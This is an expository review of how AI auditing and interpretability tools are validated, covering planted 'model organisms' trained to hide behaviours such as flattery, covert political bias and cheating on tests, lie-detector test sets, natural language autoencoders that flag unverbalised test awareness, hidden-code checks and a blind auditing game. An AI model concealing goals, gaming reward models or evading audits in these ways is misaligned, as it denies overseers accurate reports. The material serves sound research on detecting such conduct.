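Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a model's decision to refuse a request is related to its representation of morality. The instrument measured how much of a direction's length lies within the space spanned by three known moral directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal has little to do with morality. The measurement came from the model OLMo-3, at a formatting token just before the answer.

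As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured directions already known to be moral, leaving each one out of the space it was compared with. These directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same spread as the model's activations. Because the known moral directions did not stand out from random ones, a low score for refusal at that position could not show that anything was absent.

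The activations there vary in too few independent ways. One can estimate the effective number of dimensions with the *participation ratio*,

PR = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

where each variance belongs to one independent axis of variation. Ten axes with equal variance give a PR of 10, but if one axis has nearly all the variance, the PR is close to 1. At the formatting token it was 14.7, compared with 40 or more for the words of the request. A random direction's overlap with a three-dimensional space is roughly √(3/PR), which is 0.45 at the formatting token and only 0.27 at a PR of 40. In the narrower space, random directions overlap so much with the moral ones that little room remains for a real relationship to stand out.

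Reblitz-Richardson's remedy is to establish three things before drawing any conclusion: the instrument's reading on a random baseline, whether a positive control exceeds that baseline, and the smallest effect the test could detect. If the positive control fails, the researcher has to measure somewhere else or use another instrument. If it passes and the reading is low, the researcher can report no effect above a stated size, which is more informative than "no effect".

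Reblitz-Richardson took seven requests that the model GPT-OSS-20B refused and inserted text into its reasoning that argued for complying. None of the seven refusals changed, but the test was too small to show that the model decides early and that later arguments cannot change the decision. If 35 per cent of such refusals were reversible, all seven would still hold about 5 per cent of the time (0.65⁷), so the test could rule out only rates above about 35 per cent. The model also refused these particular requests very firmly. When Reblitz-Richardson tried a series of increasingly strong arguments, the strongest reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat.

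All this evidence comes from one research programme. It used four models, and Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each type of failure on only one or two of them. The general case for positive controls hardly depends on this evidence, but the programme's more specific rules are less secure. For example, disqualifying tokens for a low participation ratio would have wrongly excluded one model's formatting tokens, where the positive control exceeded the random baseline by 0.53 to 0.48.

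The programme also reports only the failures it caught, so nobody can tell how many it missed. An earlier paper from the programme reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. A new audit later found that this figure mostly reflected the larger scale of activations in late layers, and correcting for scale reduced the ratio to about 2. Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the checklist would have caught the error before publication.

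## AI models built with known features or hidden behaviours

To test whether a tool finds what is actually inside an AI model, researchers build models with known features or behaviours, much as physicists build phantoms, objects of known composition, to test brain scanners. Some models run a short human-written program, and others are chatbots trained to have a hidden behaviour. The chatbots make more realistic tests, but their builders know far less about what is inside them.

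### Networks that run a known program

Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers know which part of the network carries out each step of the program because the compiler put it there. But compiled weights look unlike those that training produces, so an interpretability tool that works on a compiled network may fail on an ordinary one.

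InterpBench, a later set of test networks, reduces this problem. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), InterpBench's makers train a new network to match the compiled one part by part, and penalise any contribution from parts outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights and activations are close to natural ones. But the penalty also discourages redundancy, like that of the hall light that either of two sensors could switch on, which makes real networks hard to interpret.

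Because researchers know the circuit, they can count the real connections a method misses separately from the false ones it reports. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports these counts for three circuit-finding methods tested on 16 of these networks. Most of the errors were missed connections, which made up between 72 and 81 per cent of each method's total.

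Making more of these networks is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 programs. One took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left 8. Without that check, the 21 networks would have been labelled with programs they don't implement. The remaining 8 may also be the programs that are easiest for a network to learn.

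*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses both InterpBench and circuits that researchers had earlier worked out in GPT-2, a real but old language model. The GPT-2 circuits are more realistic, but they are products of interpretability research, so when a new tool's result differs from one of them, the new result may be the correct one.

### Artificial features for testing the scores

Sparse autoencoders look for features, so their phantoms are sets of artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues made theirs from 3,200 independent features. SynthSAEBench, which David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso published in 2026, has 16,384 features and more structure. Of these, 10,880 form 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, as a text can mention poodles only if it mentions dogs, and two features with the same parent are never active together. A few features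 are common and most are rare. Each artificial activation is a sum with one term for every active feature:

activation = strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … + constant

Researchers know every feature and when it was active. But no language model is involved, and real activations may not be sums of separate features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin used these features to test the scores researchers use to rank autoencoders. Researchers improve autoencoders by making small design changes and keeping whichever version scores higher, so an unreliable score can send later work in the wrong direction.

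Two of the scores involve switching off dictionary items. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe for profession, trained on texts in which profession and gender always go together, so the probe can rely on either. Researchers switch off the N items most closely tied to gender and measure how much the probe's accuracy improves on balanced texts. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses a probe for each of several professions. Researchers switch off the N items whose removal most reduces one probe's accuracy, and measure how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'.

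Chanin first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Any difference between the runs is noise, and its size shows how far apart two autoencoders must be before one run of each can rank them:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, √2 accounts for the variation in both scores, and 2.78 is the 95 per cent multiplier when s is estimated from five runs. For a form of probing that uses 113 datasets, s was about 0.002 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.008. For TPP with 50 items switched off, the smallest reliable difference was 0.083 and the average score was only 0.094, so another autoencoder would have to score nearly twice as high to be reliably better.

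Chanin next tested the scores against the truth by training 35 autoencoders on the artificial activations and measuring how closely each one's dictionary matched the real features. Each dictionary had room for 4,096 items, so Chanin assumed it should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. A good score should rank the autoencoders by their true quality, which would give a rank correlation of 1.

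The last test tracked four autoencoders as they trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. If a score falls as an autoencoder learns, it probably measures something other than quality.

| Score | Variation between runs | Rank correlation with true quality | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0.2% with 113 datasets | 0.49 to 0.87 | Rises |
| SCR, 10 items off | 4.4% | 0.65 | Falls for two of the four |
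| SCR, 500 items off | 6.2% | −0.64 | Falls |
| TPP, 10 items off | 39% | −0.03 | Rises |
| TPP, 500 items off | 2.8% | 0.60 | Falls |

TPP at its usual setting of 10 items is mostly noise and has almost no relation to true quality. SCR looks better at 10 items, but at 500 the better autoencoders score worse. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder out of the true features, and even at 10 items it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR. Chanin advises researchers to abandon both scores.

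Probing with 113 datasets did best, but the synthetic test used one general form of probing, so it doesn't show that results from 113 datasets match the truth better than results from the older version's 5. Accuracy on single features also can't distinguish good autoencoders from very good ones, because it reached 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, while their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

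A more basic gap is that probing tests only an autoencoder's encoder. Chanin shuffled the directions stored in the decoder, so that each item was still active at the right times but was paired with the wrong direction. The probing score across 113 datasets stayed at 0.881. SCR and TPP, the two discredited scores, fell to about zero, and the score on an editing test called RAVEL dropped from 0.70 to 0.29, which erased most of the autoencoder's advantage on that test. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour with an autoencoder should therefore use an editing test as well as probing. The result also helps explain why Korznikov's autoencoders with random directions did so well on probing, since their encoders had still learned.

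How well a score tracks true quality depends partly on how the artificial features are built. When Chanin made the features' strengths more variable, SCR's correlation with true quality rose to 0.90, and when features were active one and a half times as often, it fell to −0.10. These figures are rough, since each comes from only five autoencoders. But a score that works on only some sets of artificial features is hard to trust, because nobody knows which set a real language model most resembles.

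### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A *model organism* is a language model that researchers have trained to have a known fault. The name comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for other animals. The researchers know what the fault is and can count how often it appears, but they don't know how the network produces it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version flatters its users, another covertly favours Russia's interests, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, one of which explicitly penalised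 confessions. This produced four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI to write many varied fragments of text, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. When the agent had to write the fragments itself, this method did no better than chat.

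Five tools worked on the models' internals. One was a sparse autoencoder. Another, the *logit lens*, converts a middle layer's activations into the words that the model would produce if it stopped there. A third, the *activation oracle*, is a second model trained to answer questions about activations in plain English. The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. On average, their value depended on how the audited model had learned its behaviour and its silence:

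| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Success with chat alone | Change with a tool for internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | By imitation | 40.2% | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | By imitation | 33.5% | +0.9 points |
| Documents | With a penalty for confessing | | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | With a penalty for confessing | | −3.8 points |

Each chat figure comes from 224 audits, so chance could shift it by about 3 points, and the smaller changes may be noise. The best prompting tool's results varied much more. It succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the first group in the table, but helped little on models trained on demonstrations. One would expect this pattern if the test models suited the method. A model that learned its behaviour from documents tends to reveal it when asked to write more documents, and a real fault may not have been learned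 that way.

The benchmark also has no blanks, since all 56 models have a hidden behaviour. The agent always makes ten guesses, and wrong ones don't lower its score. An agent with a list of the 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and succeed in 71 per cent of audits. The real agent had no list, but its success rate still doesn't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a better design for measuring false alarms. Each of its five planted models has a twin trained on the same user messages with good answers. If a tool flags both twins, it is probably responding to the training and not to the planted fault.

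Models built with a known hidden behaviour can also have faults that their builders did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit records and found that in about a fifth of them the audited model had continued past its own answer and invented the user's reply. Almost all the cases came from models trained with a penalty for confessing. About 11 per cent of the examples in the data for that training contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Without the scan, any comparison between these models and those trained differently would partly have measured the data error.

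### When the agent has the evidence and misses it

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and found several causes.

In two-thirds of the audits that offered the basic version of text continuation, the agent never tried it. One of the steering tools pushed the audited model towards honesty, but the steered model often reported faults that it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below its rate with chat alone.

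The agent also had trouble turning a clue into the right guess, which is much harder than recognising that a clue fits a known answer. One model had a habit of cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the habit.

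In other cases, the agent's success depended on its tools. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with one of the prompting tools.

A low success rate therefore doesn't show whether the tool or its user failed. LIGO's secret signals tested its scientists along with its detectors. That was the right way to test whether the observatory could make a discovery, but a poor way to find a fault in a mirror. Auditing tools need to be tested both with their users and on their own. The ranking of the tools could also change, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

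### Test sets for lie detectors

Researchers can verify most of the AuditBench behaviours by watching what the model does. Testing a lie detector requires examples in which the model also believes the opposite of what it says, and labels that depend on a model's beliefs are much less reliable.

GPT-5, which Hopkins and colleagues used as a reviewer, changed about a quarter of their labels. The researchers traced many of the changes to *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with the user. They had first labelled an answer a lie if it moved towards the user's opinion after the user expressed one, but answers also change by chance. Suppose a model that is unsure of 200 questions changes 20 answers when it sees an opinion, 10 towards the user's view and 10 away from it. The opinion has had no overall effect, but the first rule would label ten answers as lies. In a related setting, which tested whether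 models favour statements that appear to be their own, GPT-5 changed 46 per cent of the labels. Its labels often matched the researchers' own reading of a sample better than the first ones had, but the researchers say they find even their best labels hard to trust.

Cooney and colleagues found another source of bad labels in Llama 3.3 70B, the model in which Sheshadri's team planted its behaviours. They asked a version with nothing planted in it yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, training to conceal things and cheating on tests. It falsely confessed on 17 to 27 per cent of the questions, depending on the question set. At a rate of 20 per cent, an auditor who asked ten independent questions would get at least one false confession 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This does not undermine the AuditBench success rates, because the agent had to name a specific behaviour. However, it makes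 a confession from a model built on Llama weak evidence, and may help explain why steering towards honesty produced so many false leads.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of planted models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore built 13 new models that reason openly about a secret in the chain of thought and deny it in the answer. In one group, the secret is the user's gender. To test whether these models held the belief, the researchers gave them tasks that never mention the secret but where it should affect the response. The models acted on it in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, which is much better evidence of belief than a denial alone.

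The researchers used the models' chain of thought to confirm the lies, which also biases the test in favour of detectors that read it. One such detector scored 0.82 on these models, far better than the detectors that don't read it.

A probe that Cooney and colleagues developed worked well when the prompt instructed a model to keep the gender secret, but its performance collapsed when training had produced the same behaviour. This bears on all planted models, because the probe's usefulness depended on whether the lie came from the prompt or from training, even though the model's answers were similar in both cases.

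### Planted faults and natural ones

Models with planted faults are commutable, in the sense used for blood-test reference samples, if two tools compare the same way on them as on models whose faults arose unplanned. Researchers do not seem to have compared tools on a good collection of unplanned faults, but they have compared them across different kinds of planted faults, and the results differ. In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internals seemed to work better than chat on one group of models, but no better or slightly worse on the others. If the relation between two tools depends on how a fault was planted, it cannot match their relation on unplanned faults for every planting method.

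In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully. They planted three harmless habits in two small language models: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each habit, and adjusted them until nearly all the versions showed the habit about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might detect the habit more easily in one version just because it was stronger there.

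One method was meant to imitate how a fault might arise naturally. The researchers altered part of the data from the original model's *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and repeated that stage. They also made copies by training a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the habit. The activation oracle's success varied greatly:

| How the model got the habit | Average success of the activation oracle |
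|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| The original preference training, with altered data | 10.8% |
| Copied from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Copied from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from a model with preference training | 5.6% |

Chance in training does not seem to explain the differences, because the results barely changed when the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in a different order. The researchers suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style that affects the model, whereas a copy learns only from another model's ordinary answers. The ranking of training methods also varied by habit and by tool, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct for the training method.

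The usual worry is that planted faults are too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 planted models and found that simple tools could often reveal the subject of the training, even from unrelated text. The paper recommended mixing in unrelated training data to hide the traces. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed equal amounts of the original and unrelated data, the activation oracle did clearly worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four.

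Most of these successes also depended on comparing the model containing the planted fault with the original. An auditor of a new commercial model may have no fault-free version to compare it with.

Planting can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general abilities, and a judge could tell their written reasoning from the original model's about three-quarters of the time. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general knowledge and conversational quality. They found a similar link in 19 of the models from Szablewski's project.

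The pattern was less consistent in medical models that Wang and colleagues built themselves. A tool related to the logit lens revealed more about a bias concerning patients' race in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational quality. All these links are correlations, and the training may have changed several things at once. Still, a poor result on a model with a planted behaviour may reflect damage to the model as well as a weakness in the tool.

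Part of the damage is reversible. Wang and colleagues blended the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

Lowering q from 1 to 0.8 in one model restored some of its lost medical accuracy without making its bias about patients' age less frequent. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak. Blending makes a planted model more like the original. That is a sensible aim, but a model with a natural fault might differ from its predecessors in ways that blending would remove.

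### An experiment with natural faults

Planted models are useful even if they are not commutable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that with natural misbehaviour, researchers often don't know the truth and struggle to control for other differences. Researchers can also use AI agents to audit a planted model repeatedly, whereas human auditors can't start again once they have learned the answer. If a tool fails on every recipe, including those that leave obvious traces, there is little reason to think it works on natural faults. The results above are a good reason to distrust a success rate from a single recipe, and both Sheshadri's and Szablewski's teams recommend testing tools on several.

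To find out which recipes are realistic, researchers could borrow the test from laboratory medicine:

1. Collect perhaps 20 faults that developers found in their own models without having planted them, such as flattery or cheating on programming tests, and measure how often each one appears.
2. Plant the same faults in models that lack them, using several recipes, and match how often they appear. Give each planted model a twin trained on the same messages with good answers.
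3. Have auditors who don't know which models are which examine all of them with at least two unlike tools, such as a prompting tool and an activation oracle.
4. For each recipe, compare the difference between the two tools with the difference on the natural faults, having decided beforehand how large a mismatch is acceptable.

Suppose the prompting tool's success rate on natural faults is 25 percentage points higher than the oracle's, and this lead typically varies by 15 points from one fault to another. With 20 faults, the average lead would be uncertain by about 3 points (15/√20). If the oracle led by 5 points on models trained on documents, that recipe would clearly not be commutable for these two tools, and a developer who relied on it would choose the wrong tool. If the prompting tool led by 22 points on copied models, that recipe would be a reasonable stand-in for natural faults.

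The collection in the first step would contain only faults that someone had already noticed, mostly from the model's behaviour. It would lack well-hidden faults, so even a recipe that passed might be a poor guide to them. Developers could narrow this gap by adding faults they had found in training records before seeing them in the model's answers.

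## Agreement between interpretability tools and between auditors

Auditors of commercial AI models have no planted fault to check their tools against, so they often rely on agreement instead. A finding seems more believable if a second tool gives the same reading or a second team reaches the same conclusion. Agreement adds less support if the two tools or teams could have made the same mistake.

### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

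Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, released in May 2026, is a useful case because its developers compared its readings with several other kinds of evidence. The autoencoder has two networks, one trained to describe activations in English and the other to rebuild the activations from those descriptions (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

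Both networks started as copies of the model under study, and at first the describing network produced nonsense. The team therefore asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained one network to turn activations into these guesses and the other to turn the guesses back into activations. The pair typically recovered 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. The team then rewarded descriptions that led to more accurate reconstructions, which roughly doubled that figure.

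Šekrst and Geld's comparison with a cloakroom ticket suggests that good reconstruction is evidence that the two networks are consistent with each other, not that the descriptions are true. Similarly, two schoolchildren who have agreed that "my aunt is ill" means "meet me at four" can use the message to arrange a meeting whether or not the aunt is ill.

Fraser-Taliente's team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the networks were not relying on exact wording. But a code that used false statements to carry information would also pass this test, because paraphrasing and translation preserve a statement's meaning even when it is false.

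Other researchers later tested this more directly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another from deliberately false starting guesses written by Claude. For a text about a Latin American textile craft, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

| Starting guesses | Variance recovered at the end | True statements before reward training | True statements after it |
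|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations about equally well, although one made roughly ten times as many true statements as the other. One likely reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and the end carries much of the information. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each guess, which concerns the end of the text, still recovered 67 per cent of the variance.

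Reward training removes some errors. When the researchers added to every guess a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, training removed it within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it did not help to tell activations apart. A false statement can help if it varies with the text.

Qwen is a small, dated model, and the researchers used a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. About 64 per cent of its statements about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28 per cent of those about named people and things and 24 per cent of those about details. But it recovered only 61 per cent of the variance, less than either Qwen autoencoder.

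Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, while reconstruction improved. In one case, the prompt was a line of verse about a carrot, but the description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the team gives them more weight. This is sensible, but the team could establish the pattern only for statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading. It is an assumption that the pattern also holds for statements about what a model is planning.

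### Corroborating a reading

The most convincing corroboration came from training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples. These examples existed before the autoencoder did, so they could not share its errors. They support the team's explanation of the fault, but not every phrase in the descriptions.

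In another case, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The team then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. The graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. The agreement between these different methods is useful, but both use activations from the same model.

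The team also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They asked Claude for a random odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did. Because the edit changed only that word, it probably affected something the model was using to choose. The result is fragile, because the preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

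No file or calculation can settle whether a model represents a conversation as a test, so the team changed conditions that should make this more or less likely. The readings moved as expected. For each transcript, the team took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware if any of them referred to being tested. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in its written output.

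Counting any one of 50 descriptions makes false alarms easy. If one description in a thousand refers to a test by mistake, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

The team used 50 real coding sessions as a blank, and the tool flagged two of them. They treated this 4 per cent as the approximate level of noise, but with so few sessions the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Some of the evaluations with rates just above 5 per cent may therefore reflect only noise.

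In both flagged sessions, people were discussing how to design evaluations. The tool had apparently responded to the topic of testing, which is a failure of discriminant evidence. A multitrait-multimethod matrix, the table of correlations that psychologists use to separate traits from methods, could measure how often this happens. It would need at least two traits, such as "the model represents this as a test" and "the text is about tests", and at least two methods, such as the autoencoder and a probe. The transcripts would need to include both real conversations about testing and tests that never mention testing, because otherwise the two traits would be correlated.

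### When three detectors agree

Suppose an auditor has three deception detectors, each of which is right 80 per cent of the time on deceptive and honest answers alike. One answer in a hundred is deceptive. If the detectors' errors are independent, all three catch a deceptive answer 51 per cent of the time (0.8³) and all three wrongly flag an honest one 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). The share of unanimous alarms that are right is

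(0.01 × 0.512) / (0.01 × 0.512 + 0.99 × 0.008) = 39%

If the detectors share all their errors, the second and third add no information, and a unanimous alarm is correct only 4 per cent of the time. Most real sets of tools probably fall between fully shared and fully independent errors. The middle rows of this table assume that the detectors share a single verdict on some fraction of answers and err independently on the rest.

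| Answers with a common verdict | Deceptive answers flagged by all three, per 10,000 answers | Honest answers flagged by all three | Unanimous alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 79 | 39% |
| A tenth | 54 | 269 | 17% |
| Half | 66 | 1,030 | 6% |
| All | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |

Unanimous alarms lose most of their reliability with only a little sharing. When just a tenth of answers get a common verdict instead of independent ones, more than four in five unanimous alarms are false. Such an alarm can still be a good reason to read a transcript, but it is weak evidence for accusing a model of deception.

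Tools that read the same activations can easily share errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model with a hidden interest in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Their autoencoder revealed this interest when it read a layer just before the middle of the model, but not when they trained it on one two-thirds of the way through. Three tools that read the deeper layer might all have given the same wrong result.

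Training labels are another source of shared error. If researchers label role-play as lying, every probe they train on those labels may learn to flag fiction. In a study by Hopkins and colleagues, a reviewer changed about a quarter of the lie labels, which shows that labeling mistakes on this scale are realistic.

Different tools can also rely on the same or similar models to evaluate their results. In the autoencoder study, one Claude model wrote the starting guesses, another judged whether statements were true, a third carried out audits and a fourth graded them. If these models tend to misread the same kinds of text, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the grader could tell whether a description referred to a test, but it does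 not show that the descriptions were right about the model, because both the people and the grader judged only the text of the descriptions.

### Estimating errors without labels

For tools that return a score, the formula for three instruments with independent errors could in principle estimate each tool's error. For tools that answer yes or no, the equivalent is *latent-class analysis*, as in Hui and Walter's calculation for medical tests. Three deception detectors can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100 per cent, so only seven of them are independent. This matches the number of unknowns: how common deception is, how often each detector catches it, and how often each detector clears an honest answer.

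As in triple collocation, the calculation uses all the data, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent. If the three detectors in the example shared all their errors, they would always agree, and they would flag 20.6 per cent of answers. The calculation would then give a deception rate of 20.6 per cent and perfect accuracy for all three detectors.

With a fourth detector, the auditor would have 15 numbers from which to estimate 9 unknowns. The auditor could use the six spare numbers to find some shared errors, but not one that affects all four detectors equally. The auditor would also need many answers. Ten thousand would contain only about 100 deceptive ones, and even with perfect labels, an estimated detection rate of 80 per cent would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

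The calculation sorts answers into the two groups that best explain the pattern of agreement, but it doesn't identify what the detectors have in common. The groups might be fiction and fact rather than deception and honesty. To find out, an auditor would still have to read a sample from each group, or check whether the models that gave the supposedly deceptive answers act on what they deny.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

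Auditors can make shared mistakes too. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game to test whether human teams could discover a planted objective. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

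Four teams had three days to identify a model's objective, which they had not been told. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the objective from the model, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

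The failure of the team with the least access is weak evidence that auditors need more than a chat interface, though they may well need it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be that team. The team also lacked both the weights and the data, so the game does not show which mattered more. Every model audited had a hidden objective, so the game gave no estimate of how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

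Later experiments with AI agents suggest that the data mattered greatly. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents in an earlier study succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The tool may have served mainly to search for incriminating documents. If three teams find the same document, their agreement is only one piece of evidence. This would matter in an audit of a model with unknown faults, though it did not in the game, where the organisers knew the answer.

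Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of runs when it had the autoencoder but no training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. The autoencoder improved the success rate, but most runs still failed. At a success rate of 13 per cent, ten independent runs would have a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but the developer would have to work out which reports were correct.

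Agents that could search only the early training text, where the invented documents were, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access tended to assume that the fault came from later training, so they looked there first. Several auditors who shared this assumption would all start in the wrong place.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have run exercises closer to a laboratory round-robin. In late 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on its general knowledge, tendency to invent facts and performance in several languages. In 2025 they ran further joint exercises, one on safety in ten languages and another on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In the first exercise, the members found that small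 differences in method could change the results, as had also happened in the seventy analyses of one set of brain scans.

These exercises tested what models wrote and did, not their activations, so the results are evidence about the reliability of behavioural tests. They do not show whether two teams would find the same feature inside a model. The institutes could also have compared interpretability tools on Llama, because its weights are public.

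### Assessors inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises. One argument for this is that a model can do serious damage inside a company long before its release, but outsiders have usually been able to test only the final version (Apollo Research, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026).

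In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can require the six-person team to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto publication of the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

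METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not what its models represent inside. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what it had to leave out. It had weaker terms in an earlier, pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, where it drafted the summary and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it (METR, 2026).

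In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of most of the assessors' assignments, and Transluce published its own terms.

| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' safeguards, and whether tests, monitoring or written reasoning would reveal it |
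| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, followed by a test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward |

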